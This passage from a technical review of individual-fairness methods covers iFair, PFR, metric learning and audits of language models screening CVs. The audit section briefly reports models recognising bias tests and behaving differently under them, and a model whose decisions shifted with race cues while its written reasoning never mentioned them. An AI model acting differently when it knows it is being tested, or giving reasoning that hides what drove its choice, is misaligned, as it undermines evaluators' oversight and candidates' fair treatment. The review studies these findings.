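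| BIOS | FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | 0.98 | 33% | 0.72 |
| BIOS | FA\*IR, p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 77% | 0.72 |

#### Utility

On Xing, iFair raised NDCG@10 (NDCG over the top ten places) from 0.57 to 0.97, whereas in the tests by Lahoti and colleagues it lowered utility on the same profiles. The main difference is that linear regression had reproduced the Xing score perfectly from the original data, while RankNet reached only 0.57, which left a lot of room for improvement. A search has at most 40 profiles, and 40 percent of them went into the test set, leaving about 24 to learn from and 16 to rank.

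It is also unclear what the 0.97 measures. The researchers' plots show that iFair and LFR changed the candidates' scores as well as their features, but the researchers don't say whether they used the original or changed scores as the truth. If they used the changed scores, a high NDCG would mean only that the changed data were easy to learn. In the plots, iFair clearly separated relevant from irrelevant candidates, which would make its data easy to learn.

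On BIOS, iFair lowered NDCG@10 from 0.86 to 0.52. Some loss is desirable because the BIOS score is biased by design, and a fairer ranking should depart from it. But LFR brought in almost as many under-represented candidates with an NDCG@10 of 0.77, so better balance didn't require such a large drop.

The loss multipliers may explain some of the difference between the datasets. Rus and colleagues multiplied the fairness loss by 5 and the reconstruction loss by 0.1 throughout. Because the fairness loss grows with the number of pairs, these multipliers emphasized fairness far more in an occupation with thousands of biographies than in a Xing search with 24 training profiles.

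FA\*IR's high figures are not directly comparable with the others, because FA\*IR probably started from the true scores instead of RankNet's predictions. Promoting under-represented candidates in a list with an NDCG of 0.57 could hardly raise the NDCG to 0.98.

#### Representation of women and men

Averages hide the fact that every method of changing the data helped in some occupations and did harm in others.

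| Data | Method | Under-represented gender gained | Over-represented gender gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS (28 occupations) | CIF-Rank | 13 | 8 |
| BIOS | LFR | 20 | 7 |
| BIOS | iFair | 17 | 7 |
| Xing (44 occupations) | CIF-Rank | 22 | 17 |
| Xing | LFR | 19 | 17 |
| Xing | iFair | 14 | 20 |

Rus and colleagues conclude that all the methods improved diversity in most occupations on both datasets. Their own counts contradict this for iFair on Xing, where the gender that was already ahead gained in 20 occupations and the other gender in only 14. In their slides, they describe iFair's effect on diversity more accurately as "more noticeable but unstable".

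The possible gain on Xing was only eight points, and iFair achieved none of it. FA\*IR reached 38 percent whether p was 0.5 or 0.9, presumably because the test lists contained no more under-represented candidates to promote.

Rus and colleagues suspect that candidates' permitted attributes act as proxies for gender. iFair preserves the distances between candidates on those attributes, so if women and men differ in them, it keeps the two groups apart. Rus and colleagues had already warned of this in 2023.

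#### Whether the measure of individual fairness could move

Individual fairness stayed at 0.85 on Xing and 0.72 on BIOS, apart from a change of 0.01 for CIF-Rank. Rus and colleagues infer that changing the data did not affect individual fairness, so they see no trade-off with group fairness. But the score also stayed the same when FA\*IR with p at 0.9 raised the under-represented gender's share on BIOS from 20 to 77 percent. Such a large change would probably not leave similar candidates exactly as close together as before.

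The measure is labelled yNN in their results, but it is not the consistency score from the original iFair tests. It compares the distance between two candidates' features with the difference in their exposure, meaning the attention they get from their ranks. The closer these two numbers are across pairs, the closer the measure is to 1.

Such a measure can give the same score to every ranking. Suppose it is one minus the average discrepancy, and that ranks 1, 2 and 3 give exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The distances between three candidates are 0.5 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 1.0 for A and C, which average 0.7. In any ranking, the exposure gaps between pairs are 0.37, 0.13 and 0.5, which average 0.33. No gap exceeds any distance, so the average discrepancy is always 0.7 − 0.33 = 0.37. All six possible rankings therefore score 0.63, even those that put A and B, the most similar pair, at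 opposite ends of the list.

The same happens in a longer list whenever exposure gaps are smaller than distances for nearly every pair. Rus and colleagues don't give enough detail to confirm that this happened. Even so, the flat result is poor evidence either that iFair failed to improve individual fairness or that the other methods didn't harm it.

### Subgroups that combine several attributes

In their second study, Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026), in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*, used iFair as a baseline for methods that target intersectional groups, such as non-European women. They again trained RankNet, this time on three datasets:

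- 4,163 defendants from COMPAS, ranked from low to high risk, so that those at the top get release or support
- BIOS, with 27 occupations and groups formed by gender and nationality
- 10,766 people from MEPS, an American health survey, ranked by their use of medical care as a stand-in for need.

The table shows the most disadvantaged subgroup's share of the top 500 for COMPAS, the top ten for BIOS and the top 100 for MEPS.

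| Data | Most disadvantaged subgroup, original → iFair | NDCG, original → iFair | iFair's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 10% → 15% | 1.00 → 0.97 | 224 s |
| BIOS | 11% → 13% | 0.71 → 0.72 | 1,208 s |
| MEPS, two attributes | 17% → 22% | 0.75 → 0.76 | 927 s |
| MEPS, three attributes | 1% → 3% | 0.75 → 0.75 | 946 s |

These are good results for a method that has no group measure in its objective. On COMPAS, the gain was 25 more people from the most disadvantaged subgroup among the 500, and no rival did better. On BIOS, the gain was only a fifth of a person per list. The overall mix of subgroups also moved closer to the ideal on all three datasets. However, the study measured only utility and group fairness, so it can't show whether iFair treated similar individuals more alike.

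#### The group variant, gFair

gFair, the researchers' own adaptation of iFair, did not clearly beat it. For a person from group u and another from group v, it uses the same squared discrepancy as iFair,

(d(x̃_u, x̃_v) − d(x_u\*, x_v\*))²,

and it adds a separate loss of the same form for pairs within a group. With every pair of groups included and equal multipliers, the two losses together cover the same pairs as iFair's fairness loss. gFair departs from iFair only when the user weights the two losses differently or leaves some comparisons out.

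The paper's main proposal is to leave out some comparisons. The version that needs the least computation compares only two opposite groups, such as non-European women and European men. On MEPS with three attributes, this cut gFair's training time from 3,609 seconds to 98. But the most disadvantaged subgroup got 1 to 3 percent of places with the versions of gFair, no more than with iFair. The best version of a similar extension of LFR gave that subgroup 9 percent.

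iFair's gains became unstable in simulations. Rus and colleagues invented candidates with some education and experience, then applied a uniform bias to each disadvantaged group. If that bias lowered the recorded education and experience, equally able candidates from different groups would differ in their permitted attributes, and iFair would again keep them apart.

#### Two different results on BIOS

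On BIOS, iFair cut NDCG by 0.34 in the first study and raised it by 0.01 in the second. The studies differed in several ways. The first used the similarity between biography and occupation as the score, while the second lists it among the extracted features. The second study also capped the data at 5,000 samples and states that it measured NDCG against the original scores. It tuned the loss multipliers between 0 and 1, which excludes the first study's fairness multiplier of 5.

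The tuning is the most likely explanation, because an excessive fairness weight can flatten or distort the data, but the features may have mattered too. The original data alone gave 0.86 in one study and 0.71 in the other, so the two ranking tasks clearly differed. The shares of candidates aren't comparable either, because the first study counted two genders and the second counted four combinations of gender and nationality. The two results do show that the amount of utility lost with iFair depends heavily on the set-up.

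### Changing labels instead of records

*iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2022) changes the training labels and leaves people's records unchanged. If two similar applicants have different labels, such as "invite" and "reject", the pair counts as a violation, and more similar pairs get more weight. iFlipper searches for the smallest number of label changes that brings the total weight of violations under a limit the user chooses. If one of three similar applicants is labeled "invite" and the other two "reject", changing the "invite" label removes two violations.

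Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. iFlipper therefore solves a linear program that allows fractional labels, then rounds them without exceeding the limit.

The researchers compared iFlipper with LFR, iFair and PFR, a later method that Lahoti helped develop. The table shows accuracy on the Census income data after tuning each method to roughly the same consistency score.

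| Downstream model | Consistency | LFR | iFair | PFR | iFlipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.815 | 0.797 | 0.826 | 0.844 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.808 | 0.851 |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.844 | 0.848 |

iFair came last with two of the three models. This comparison avoids a weakness of the original tests, in which each method ended up with a different mix of accuracy and consistency. The order was much the same when the researchers defined similar people by a maximum distance instead of by nearest neighbours.

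iFair was much slower than LFR and iFlipper. On COMPAS, it took an average of 29,930 seconds (more than eight hours), compared with 786 for LFR and 6 to 9 for iFlipper. Fitting iFair to the full Census training data took more than a day, so the researchers used a sample. Rus and colleagues ran iFair on a version of COMPAS in only 224 seconds. Neither COMPAS figure is typical, because the time depends on the number of columns, the settings and the code.

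iFlipper had an advantage in this contest, because it reduces violations under the same definition of similarity that the consistency score uses, and iFair cannot take such a definition as input. It also works only for yes-or-no labels, so it offers nothing for rankings. And it treats a difference in labels between similar people as bias. That is reasonable for past hiring decisions, which may have been arbitrary, but changing a label falsifies the record when the label states a fact, such as a loan default.

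### Language models that read CVs

iFair needs a table with a column for each attribute. A language model reads the CV as text, so there is no gender column to weight or delete. Researchers instead test these models with pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or another cue to race or gender. In the terms of individual fairness, the distance between such candidates is zero and their outcomes should be identical.

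Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the result depends on the rest of the prompt. They gave commercial and open models real résumés from the information technology sector, with names that signalled race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the differences in interview rates were close to zero. They then added the name, location and culture of a real company, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

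The models differed by up to 12 percentage points in their treatment of demographic groups, always favouring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking models to reason before deciding removed the gap in one setting, but it returned with the 10 percent rule. Claude 4 Sonnet decided differently on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

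Newer audits find smaller gaps, but they use prompts with less detail. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a Black or White name. For GPT-3.5, from 2023, the rate of yes answers was 2.12 percentage points higher for White names. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American firms had found a gap of 1.6 points. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a preference for Black names, of at most 3.01 points. For gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8. Only one model dates from 2023, so the evidence for the claimed reversal between generations is weak.

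Those gaps are group averages, so they understate how often identical candidates got different answers. Llama 3.1 8B, with the gap of 3.01 points, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15 percent. Most of these differences cancel out in the average because they go in opposite directions. The lowest count among the later models was 547 pairs, or 2.3 percent, so even models with no measurable racial gap violated individual fairness at least that often. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since any two names might produce different answers.

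For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models had to rate, accept or rank applicants in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in acceptance between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.2. One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues, so the results evidently depend on the wording and profiles used.

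Being listed first raised candidates by 0.11 ranks. In standard deviations, this effect was roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, but the difference between the two effects was not significant.

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result does not establish how the same models behave in a real recruitment system. When the models saw identical applications side by side, they treated them as tied every time, and when asked, they usually recognised such a request as a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that included profiles of different quality to hide the comparison. They also used minimal prompts, without the company details that had brought out bias in the tests by Karvonen and Marks.

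Names are also only one cue, as Tan and colleagues showed with nameless résumés that differed in languages and hobbies. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 620 résumés, all variants of 20 written for jobs in Sydney. They list the same language and differ only in a passage about community work, activities and interests. Such cues are spread over ordinary sentences, so software can't delete them field by field.

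### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy that resembles iFair more closely than an instruction does. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Many concepts, including race and gender, each correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. The researchers used synthetic decision scenarios to find the directions for race and gender, then neutralised them while the model processed real résumés.

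For each attribute and layer, the method takes these steps:

1. Average the activations for each of two groups, for example texts about Black and about White people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure both averages along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. Replace every activation v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u.

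If the two groups average 1 and 3 along the race direction, the midpoint b is 2. The edit then moves an activation at 2.7 to 2 and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. Every candidate ends up with the same value for race, at least along this direction. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged some models.

In the four open models tested, the edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. It also worked when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network. That test compared Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit didn't work by making the models reject or accept everyone.

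Like iFair, this method changes the representation, not the decision step, and tries to keep all information unrelated to the protected attribute. It loses much less of that information because it edits only one direction per attribute, while iFair replaces each record with a blend of a few prototypes. The college result also shows the method acting on a proxy, which iFair would treat as a legitimate difference between candidates unless the user marked it as protected.

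But the edit has no counterpart to iFair's distance. It makes the model treat candidates more alike when they differ only in race or gender, the part of individual fairness where the distance is zero. It does nothing for two candidates of the same group whose experience differs by a month. The user must also name the groups in advance, and Karvonen and Marks covered only two pairs, Black and White, and male and female. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed commercial model can't apply it, whereas any downstream model can use iFair's output.

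A single direction may not capture everything a model represents about gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) studies nonlinear methods and tests them on the same collection of biographies that Rus and colleagues used. The aim is to remove gender while keeping profession. The paper also uses a steering method to convert a representation from one gender to the other, then checks whether a classifier can still identify the profession. This is similar to the idea behind CIF-Rank, which considers what a candidate's record would look like if the candidate belonged to another group.

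### Trials with recruiters

No published study appears to have tested iFair with real recruiters. Both Amsterdam studies simulate hiring with existing data, and Rus and colleagues acknowledge that recruiters may consider attributes that the datasets don't include. In 2026 they called for tests in real systems.

The closest thing to one comes from InfoJobs, a large Spanish recruitment company, which worked with FINDHR, the European research project that funded the 2024 comparison. According to WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025), InfoJobs built a dashboard to monitor discrimination and a demonstrator that modifies the candidate-ranking algorithm to show how fairness adjustments change the order. WIDE+ calls the results "highly encouraging", but a demonstrator of this kind doesn't show whom recruiters then invite.

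## Choosing the distance: attributes, human judgments and learned metrics

The Lipschitz condition and iFair's fairness loss both start from a distance between people, and neither can correct a bad one. In the example with three job applicants, B had a 0.9 chance of an interview because A and B were 0.1 apart. If somebody had put the same two applicants 0.4 apart, B's chance would have been 0.6.

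### Who should set the distance

Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect how similar two people really are for the task or, where nobody knows this, the best approximation society can agree on. They thought it should be public and open to constant revision. They expected that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, so that lenders could not decide for themselves who counts as similar.

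Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying the availability of such a distance was one of the hardest parts of their framework, but argued that many institutions already use one. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and some colleges combine grades with test scores. But existing scores can reflect past discrimination, as Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) point out for credit scores in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*. Dwork and colleagues also allowed for adjusted distances, and mentioned admissions offices that add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, a standardised test for American college admission.

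Dwork and colleagues thought that machine learning could be used to learn much of the distance between people of the same group, while comparisons across groups might need human insight. One proposal was to build a distance for the general population first. Experts would then match each member of the protected group with a comparable person from that population, and the distances would follow from the matches. They left open how many expert answers this would take.

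iFair needs no experts, because it computes the distance from the recorded attributes.

### When the recorded attributes are skewed

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum criticised this feature of their own method in the same year they published it. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), they argue that a weighted distance over attributes captures only a small part of what Dwork and colleagues had in mind, and they give two examples.

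Students can take the SAT several times and report only their best score, but every attempt costs money. Suppose two equally able students have scores that vary between sittings with a standard deviation of 30 points. If one takes the test three times and the other takes it once, the first will on average report a score about 25 points higher. iFair treats those 25 points as a real difference, even if the user marks race and income as protected. Marking the score as protected would also discard its useful information.

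The other example is academic hiring. Successful researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, because the two fields have different publication cultures. Here are invented figures for three researchers in each field:

| Position in own field | Machine learning | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 9,000 citations | 2,000 citations |
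| Middle third | 4,000 citations | 900 citations |
| Bottom third | 1,000 citations | 300 citations |

If distance is measured only by citation counts, the best programming-language researcher is closest to the weakest machine-learning researcher. An experienced recruiter can tell that these two aren't similar candidates, but would struggle to write a formula for the distance between any two people.

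### Links between people instead of distances

In Lahoti and colleagues' method, Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), experts answer an easier question, whether two people are equally deserving. Their answers form a fairness graph, a network linking each pair of people who should get similar outcomes. Experts can judge pairs directly or sort people into classes of equal merit, in which case everyone in a class is linked to everyone else in it. They need to judge only a sample of the people in the training data, and no one who applies later.

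Lahoti and colleagues don't trust judges to compare people from very different groups directly, because even well-meaning judges may share a widespread bias. For such groups, they ask for a separate ranking within each group and link people in the same quantile, or slice, of their own group's ranking. In the table above, this links the researcher with 9,000 citations to the one with 2,000. Dwork and colleagues had wanted human insight for these comparisons between groups, which PFR doesn't ask people to make.

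Quantile matching replaces the judges' possible bias with the assumption that the groups are equally deserving overall. If one field attracted stronger researchers, the links would be wrong at every level.

#### The two losses and the constraint

PFR gives each person i a short list of numbers, z_i, as a representation. It uses two networks. In the fairness graph, W^F_ij is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The other network comes from the data and links each person to their nearest neighbours on the permitted attributes. Its weight W^X_ij is exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/t) for neighbours and 0 for everyone else, where the user chooses t. Each network has a loss of the same form:

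Loss_X = Σ_i Σ_j ‖z_i − z_j‖² W^X_ij

Loss_F = Σ_i Σ_j ‖z_i − z_j‖² W^F_ij

The method minimises (1 − γ) Loss_X + γ Loss_F, where γ runs from 0 (use only the data) to 1 (use only the judgments).

Both losses only pull linked people together, so giving everybody the same representation would bring both to zero. PFR therefore adds a constraint on V, the matrix that maps each person's record linearly to a representation, z_i = Vᵀx_i. The columns of V must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another.

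An invented example with a one-number representation shows the effect. Four applicants have these values:

| Applicant | Grades | Test score | Times the applicant took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | once |
| Q | 1 | 1 | several |
| R | 0 | 0 | once |
| S | 0 | 1 | several |

Judges link P with Q and R with S. In the data, each applicant has two nearest neighbours, both at distance 1, so all the neighbour links have the same weight w. Let z be v₁ times the grades plus v₂ times the test score, with v₁² + v₂² = 1. Then Loss_X is 4w for any v₁ and v₂, and Loss_F is 4v₂². The best choice is v₂ = 0, so the representation keeps the grades and drops the test score. This makes P and Q identical, although P is as far from Q as from R on the recorded attributes.

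In general, the solution comes from the matrix

X((1 − γ)L^X + γL^F)Xᵀ,

where X holds the records, one column per person. Each L, called a graph Laplacian, is a diagonal matrix of every person's total link weight minus the matrix of link weights. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Here the eigenvalue is half the combined loss that results from representing people by their position along that direction. PFR therefore takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of V. Standard software computes them directly, so the result doesn't depend on a starting guess as it does with iFair.

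Two weaknesses follow from the formulas, although Lahoti and colleagues don't discuss them. First, a linear function can't always make the correction that the judges want. If the number of citations were the only column, only a weight of zero would give 9,000 and 2,000 citations the same value. Second, to offset differences in citations between research fields, the function needs a column that indicates the field, directly or indirectly, for every new applicant as well.

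The constraint also does not stop PFR from giving everyone the same numbers. Lahoti and colleagues first state it for the representation itself, where it would rule this out, but then solve the problem with the constraint on V, which still permits directions along which people do not differ. When a table has one yes-or-no column per category, those columns add up to 1 for everybody, so their sum is a direction with zero loss and no information. PFR's representations did carry information in the tests below, but an engineer should remove such directions first.

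### How PFR compared with iFair

Lahoti and colleagues tested PFR on one synthetic and two real classification tasks. They used logistic regression as the downstream model and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured consistency separately on the two networks, as one minus the weighted average gap between the predictions for linked people.

The comparison with PFR added the judgments to the training records as extra columns, so that iFair, LFR and the original data would have the same information. This made the comparison only weakly equal, because new people have no judgments, and a classifier that relied on those columns would have had no values for them at test time. The results show that PFR makes better use of the judgments than adding them as columns does, but a version of iFair with the judgments in its target distance might have done better.

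#### Synthetic admissions

The synthetic data describe 1,000 applicants to graduate school, 600 of them used for training, with one score for academic performance and another for supplementary performance such as SAT results. The privileged group's supplementary scores are one standard deviation higher on average, although its members are no more able to finish the degree. Applicants succeed if their two scores add up to at least 0 in the disadvantaged group or at least 1 in the privileged group. Two models, one for each group, were used in place of the expert, and applicants counted as similar if their predicted chances of success fell in the same quantile.

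iFair and LFR mixed the two groups well, but only PFR brought the deserving members of one group close to the deserving members of the other. It had the highest consistency on the fairness graph and the highest AUC, above even the original data. In a version with 203 columns, LFR scored higher on consistency, but only by accepting almost everyone, with an AUC of about 0.55.

This is the most favourable case for PFR. The simulated expert's links agreed with the true outcomes, so following them also improved accuracy. The result shows that PFR can use correct judgments, but it gives little evidence about how the method handles doubtful ones.

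#### Violent neighbourhoods

The Crime and Communities data cover 1,993 American communities, and the classifier predicts which ones are violent. For the human judgments, Lahoti and colleagues used residents' ratings of local safety, from one to five stars, on the website Niche. They found ratings for about 1,500 communities and linked those with similar average ratings.

Only PFR raised consistency on the fairness graph above the level of the original data. iFair and LFR left it unchanged and had a lower AUC. PFR's gain came with a lower AUC and less consistency among communities with similar attributes, so the residents' ratings and the recorded attributes conflicted. Lahoti and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which source takes priority. They also warn that residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhood's safety, which may bias the graph in favour of African-American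 neighbourhoods.

They report nearly equal error rates and positive prediction rates for majority-white and other communities. The data label 35 percent of majority-white communities as violent and 86 percent of the others, so both rates could be exactly equal only if the classifier flagged violent and peaceful communities equally often.

#### COMPAS

On the COMPAS data, PFR's individual fairness, measured by consistency on the fairness graph, was similar to that of the other representation methods, and so was its AUC. It did much better on group fairness, with nearly equal error rates and positive prediction rates across groups.

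Much of that success came from how the links were made. Lahoti and colleagues ranked African-American defendants and all others separately and linked people in the same quantile, regardless of their actual risk. In the data, 55 percent of the African-American defendants and 41 percent of the others were rearrested. A model that follows the links will treat the two groups alike despite this difference. Lahoti and colleagues defend this as a deliberate stand against the historical subordination of a group. They also suspect that past discrimination has distorted the labels, though someone who thinks the labels are accurate would consider the links an error.

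The rankings came from COMPAS risk scores, so they were not human judgments either. A company calculates these scores from criminal records and questionnaires using an undisclosed formula, whereas Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public.

#### Fewer judgments

PFR needs few judgments. In the synthetic test, 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs, or one per person, were enough to reach 90 percent consistency on the fairness graph. On the Crime dataset, consistency was 59 percent with a tenth of the labels and 68 percent with all of them. Using 30 to 40 percent of the labels gave a result close to the full one. On COMPAS, consistency stayed within a few percentage points of its best value even with very few labels.

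These tests varied the number of judgments but not their quality. Lahoti and colleagues assumed strong agreement among judges and expect PFR to lose its advantage without it.

### Learning a distance from a limited number of answers

A fairness graph records only which people are equally deserving, but the Lipschitz condition requires a distance between every pair of people, far more than anyone could ask an expert to supply. Several researchers have tried to use fewer expert judgments, and their methods differ mainly in which question the expert answers.

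#### An expert who compares

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) imagines a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similarity without having to define it. The arbiter judges whether person a is closer to b or to c, which is fairly easy, and gives exact distances between two people, which is hard to do consistently. The method therefore uses exact-distance questions sparingly.

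The method relies on the fact that the Lipschitz condition stays safe if the distances are too small. An underestimate makes the rule stricter than necessary, but never permits an unfair gap. By the triangle inequality, the distance between x and y is at least

|D(r, x) − D(r, y)|

for any third person r. If r is 0.2 from x and 0.5 from y, then x and y must be at least 0.3 apart. The arbiter first sorts everyone by closeness to r, using only comparisons. The software then asks for the exact distance from r to the first and last person in the order. If these differ by more than a chosen tolerance, it splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise, everyone in that stretch gets the same distance.

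The number of exact distances grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, but sorting is still laborious. Sorting 1,000 people takes around 10,000 comparisons, or about two working weeks at half a minute each. One reference person is also rarely enough. If x and y are both 0.4 from r, the formula gives a distance of zero, although they could be up to 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several randomly chosen reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. This works well if most people have a reference person close to them.

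The result may still place person a closer to c than to b when the arbiter said the opposite, because the size of the underestimate varies from pair to pair. To cover newcomers, the software has to learn from the sorted sample whether a new person lies within a given distance of each reference person. Ilvento assumes that this is possible. The paper proves its results but includes no test with real people.

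#### Groups and pairs of comparable people

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, assume a particular form for the distance and fit it to examples. Their distance is

d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ Σ (x − y),

where x and y are numerical representations and Σ is a table of weights that the method learns. Statisticians call this kind of distance a Mahalanobis distance. iFair has one weight per column, whereas Σ also has weights for pairs of columns, so it can ignore a combination of attributes, such as the part of a citation count that goes with the research field.

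One of their two methods, FACE, starts from groups of people or words that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. It finds the directions in which the members of each group differ most and removes those directions from the distance. The other, EXPLORE, starts from pairs labeled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that a pair at distance d is labeled comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^d), which is 1 at distance 0, about 0.54 at distance 1 and about 0.09 at distance 3. It then searches for the weights that make the observed labels most likely.

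FACE gets more out of good data, because a large group contains more information than separate pairs. But if the members of a group also differ in relevant ways, FACE removes some of those differences too, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix the error. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore recommend EXPLORE where people disagree about who is comparable.

They tested both methods on word embeddings (lists of numbers like those from word2vec) and treated 1,200 popular baby names as comparable. With ordinary distances, seven standard tests showed harmful associations, for example between European-American names and pleasant words. FACE and EXPLORE each made five of the seven harmful associations statistically insignificant, though two of EXPLORE's five only just missed significance. Both methods kept harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words.

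For the census income data, the researchers had no human judgments, so they derived the pairs from the labels. A man and a woman counted as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and two people counted as incomparable if one earned more and the other less. A training method called SenSR then used the learned distance. Compared with an ordinary classifier, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for high and low earners) fell from 82.9 to 79.4 percent. The share of predictions that stayed the same when the researchers changed only a person's gender or race rose from 86.5 to 98.7 percent. Most of this gain in consistency came from SenSR itself, which had reached 78.9 percent balanced accuracy and 98.4 percent consistency with an earlier, simpler distance.

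Deriving similarity from the labels also defeats part of the purpose of individual fairness. If an employer underpays a woman, this rule treats her as similar to low-paid men instead of the better-paid men who do the same work. Lahoti and colleagues raise this objection to any method that derives similarity from the outcomes in the data.

#### Comparisons with mistakes

Ilvento's basic method needs an arbiter who never errs. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only the easy question, whether i is closer to j or to k, and allow for mistakes. They assume that the probability of the answer "k" is

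e^{d²(i, j)} / (e^{d²(i, j)} + e^{d²(i, k)}).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of describing comparisons. If the squared distances are 3 to j and 1 to k, the expert answers correctly 88 percent of the time. If they are 1.2 and 1, the expert answers correctly 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

The distance is again of the Mahalanobis type, but it is also assumed to depend on only a few combinations of attributes. Ilvento suggests this is realistic because a person comparing two college applications can't hold every detail in mind and probably judges by a few broad qualities, such as talent and work ethic.

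The method first estimates all pairwise distances from the answers and derives a rough set of weights from them. It then improves the weights by gradient descent, taking small steps that each make the observed answers more likely. The first stage matters because gradient descent can end with poor weights if it starts from a bad point. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true distance as the numbers of people and steps grow.

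The experiments used a randomly generated "true" distance and simulated the experts' answers with the same model that the method assumes. Each dataset had 120 people, and half of all possible comparisons came to more than 840,000 answers. At five seconds each, those answers would take a human panel almost 1,200 hours. The experiments therefore show that the method recovers a distance when its assumptions hold and answers are plentiful, but not that real experts answer this way or that a feasible number of answers would be enough.

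Olson and colleagues then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated distance and tested them under the true one. For each person, they searched for a nearby record on which the classifier did worse and divided its error on that record by its error on the person's own record. The average ratio was almost the same under both distances, differing by at most 0.6 percent on the five main datasets and 6.2 percent on the Crime data.

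The results are worse under the original definition, which depends on the largest ratio between two people's outcome gap and their distance. On a dataset of credit card customers, this ratio was 2.5 with the estimated distance and 0.9 with the true one. In one synthetic test, it was 14 with the estimated distance and 26 with the true one, so the classifier was nearly twice as unfair as it appeared. Olson and colleagues consider the largest ratio too unstable to be useful. This is a reasonable point about measurement, but a good average doesn't make outcomes any fairer for the pair with the largest ratio.

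#### Fairness on average for an unknown distance

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum make no assumption about the form of the distance and don't try to learn it. Experts state the distance for a random sample of pairs, and their answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. Those experts may also see information that the classifier must not use, such as a sensitive attribute. The user then chooses a collection of comparison sets, each of which is a set of pairs, such as all pairs of one young and one old applicant with similar incomes. For every set S in the collection, the classifier f must satisfy

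average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. They call this metric multifairness.

Broad sets offer little protection. If one ethnic group has much better credit on average than another, the average distance between them is large, and a lender could treat everyone in the first group better than the best-qualified members of the second. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a rich collection of overlapping sets, such as all those defined by a few yes-or-no conditions. The number of expert answers required grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so squaring the number of sets roughly doubles the answers required. But halving the tolerance roughly quadruples them, and the method cannot protect very small sets.

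Individuals get only a partial guarantee. In a set with an average distance of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.02, the gap between predictions exceeds the distance by no more than 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, for at least 80 percent of pairs. The remaining pairs have no such limit, and a rejected applicant can't tell which pairs those are. Kim and colleagues prove their results but report no experiments. One practical advantage is that an advertising platform could apply the method to an advertiser's finished predictions without access to the data behind them.

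#### Existing ratings

All these methods need new answers from experts, but many organisations already hold ratings of individuals. People find relative judgments easier to make than absolute ones, but absolute ones are often easier to obtain, so *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) examines whether a distance can be learned from them. However, old ratings also preserve any biases the raters had.

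### Judges who disagree or share a bias

EXPLORE and the Bradley-Terry method can both cope with random mistakes in the judges' answers, because these average out over many answers, but neither method removes a bias that the judges share. If every judge places women slightly further from the best candidates than equally qualified men, both methods will treat this as part of the true distance, and more answers will only make the estimate of the biased distance more precise.

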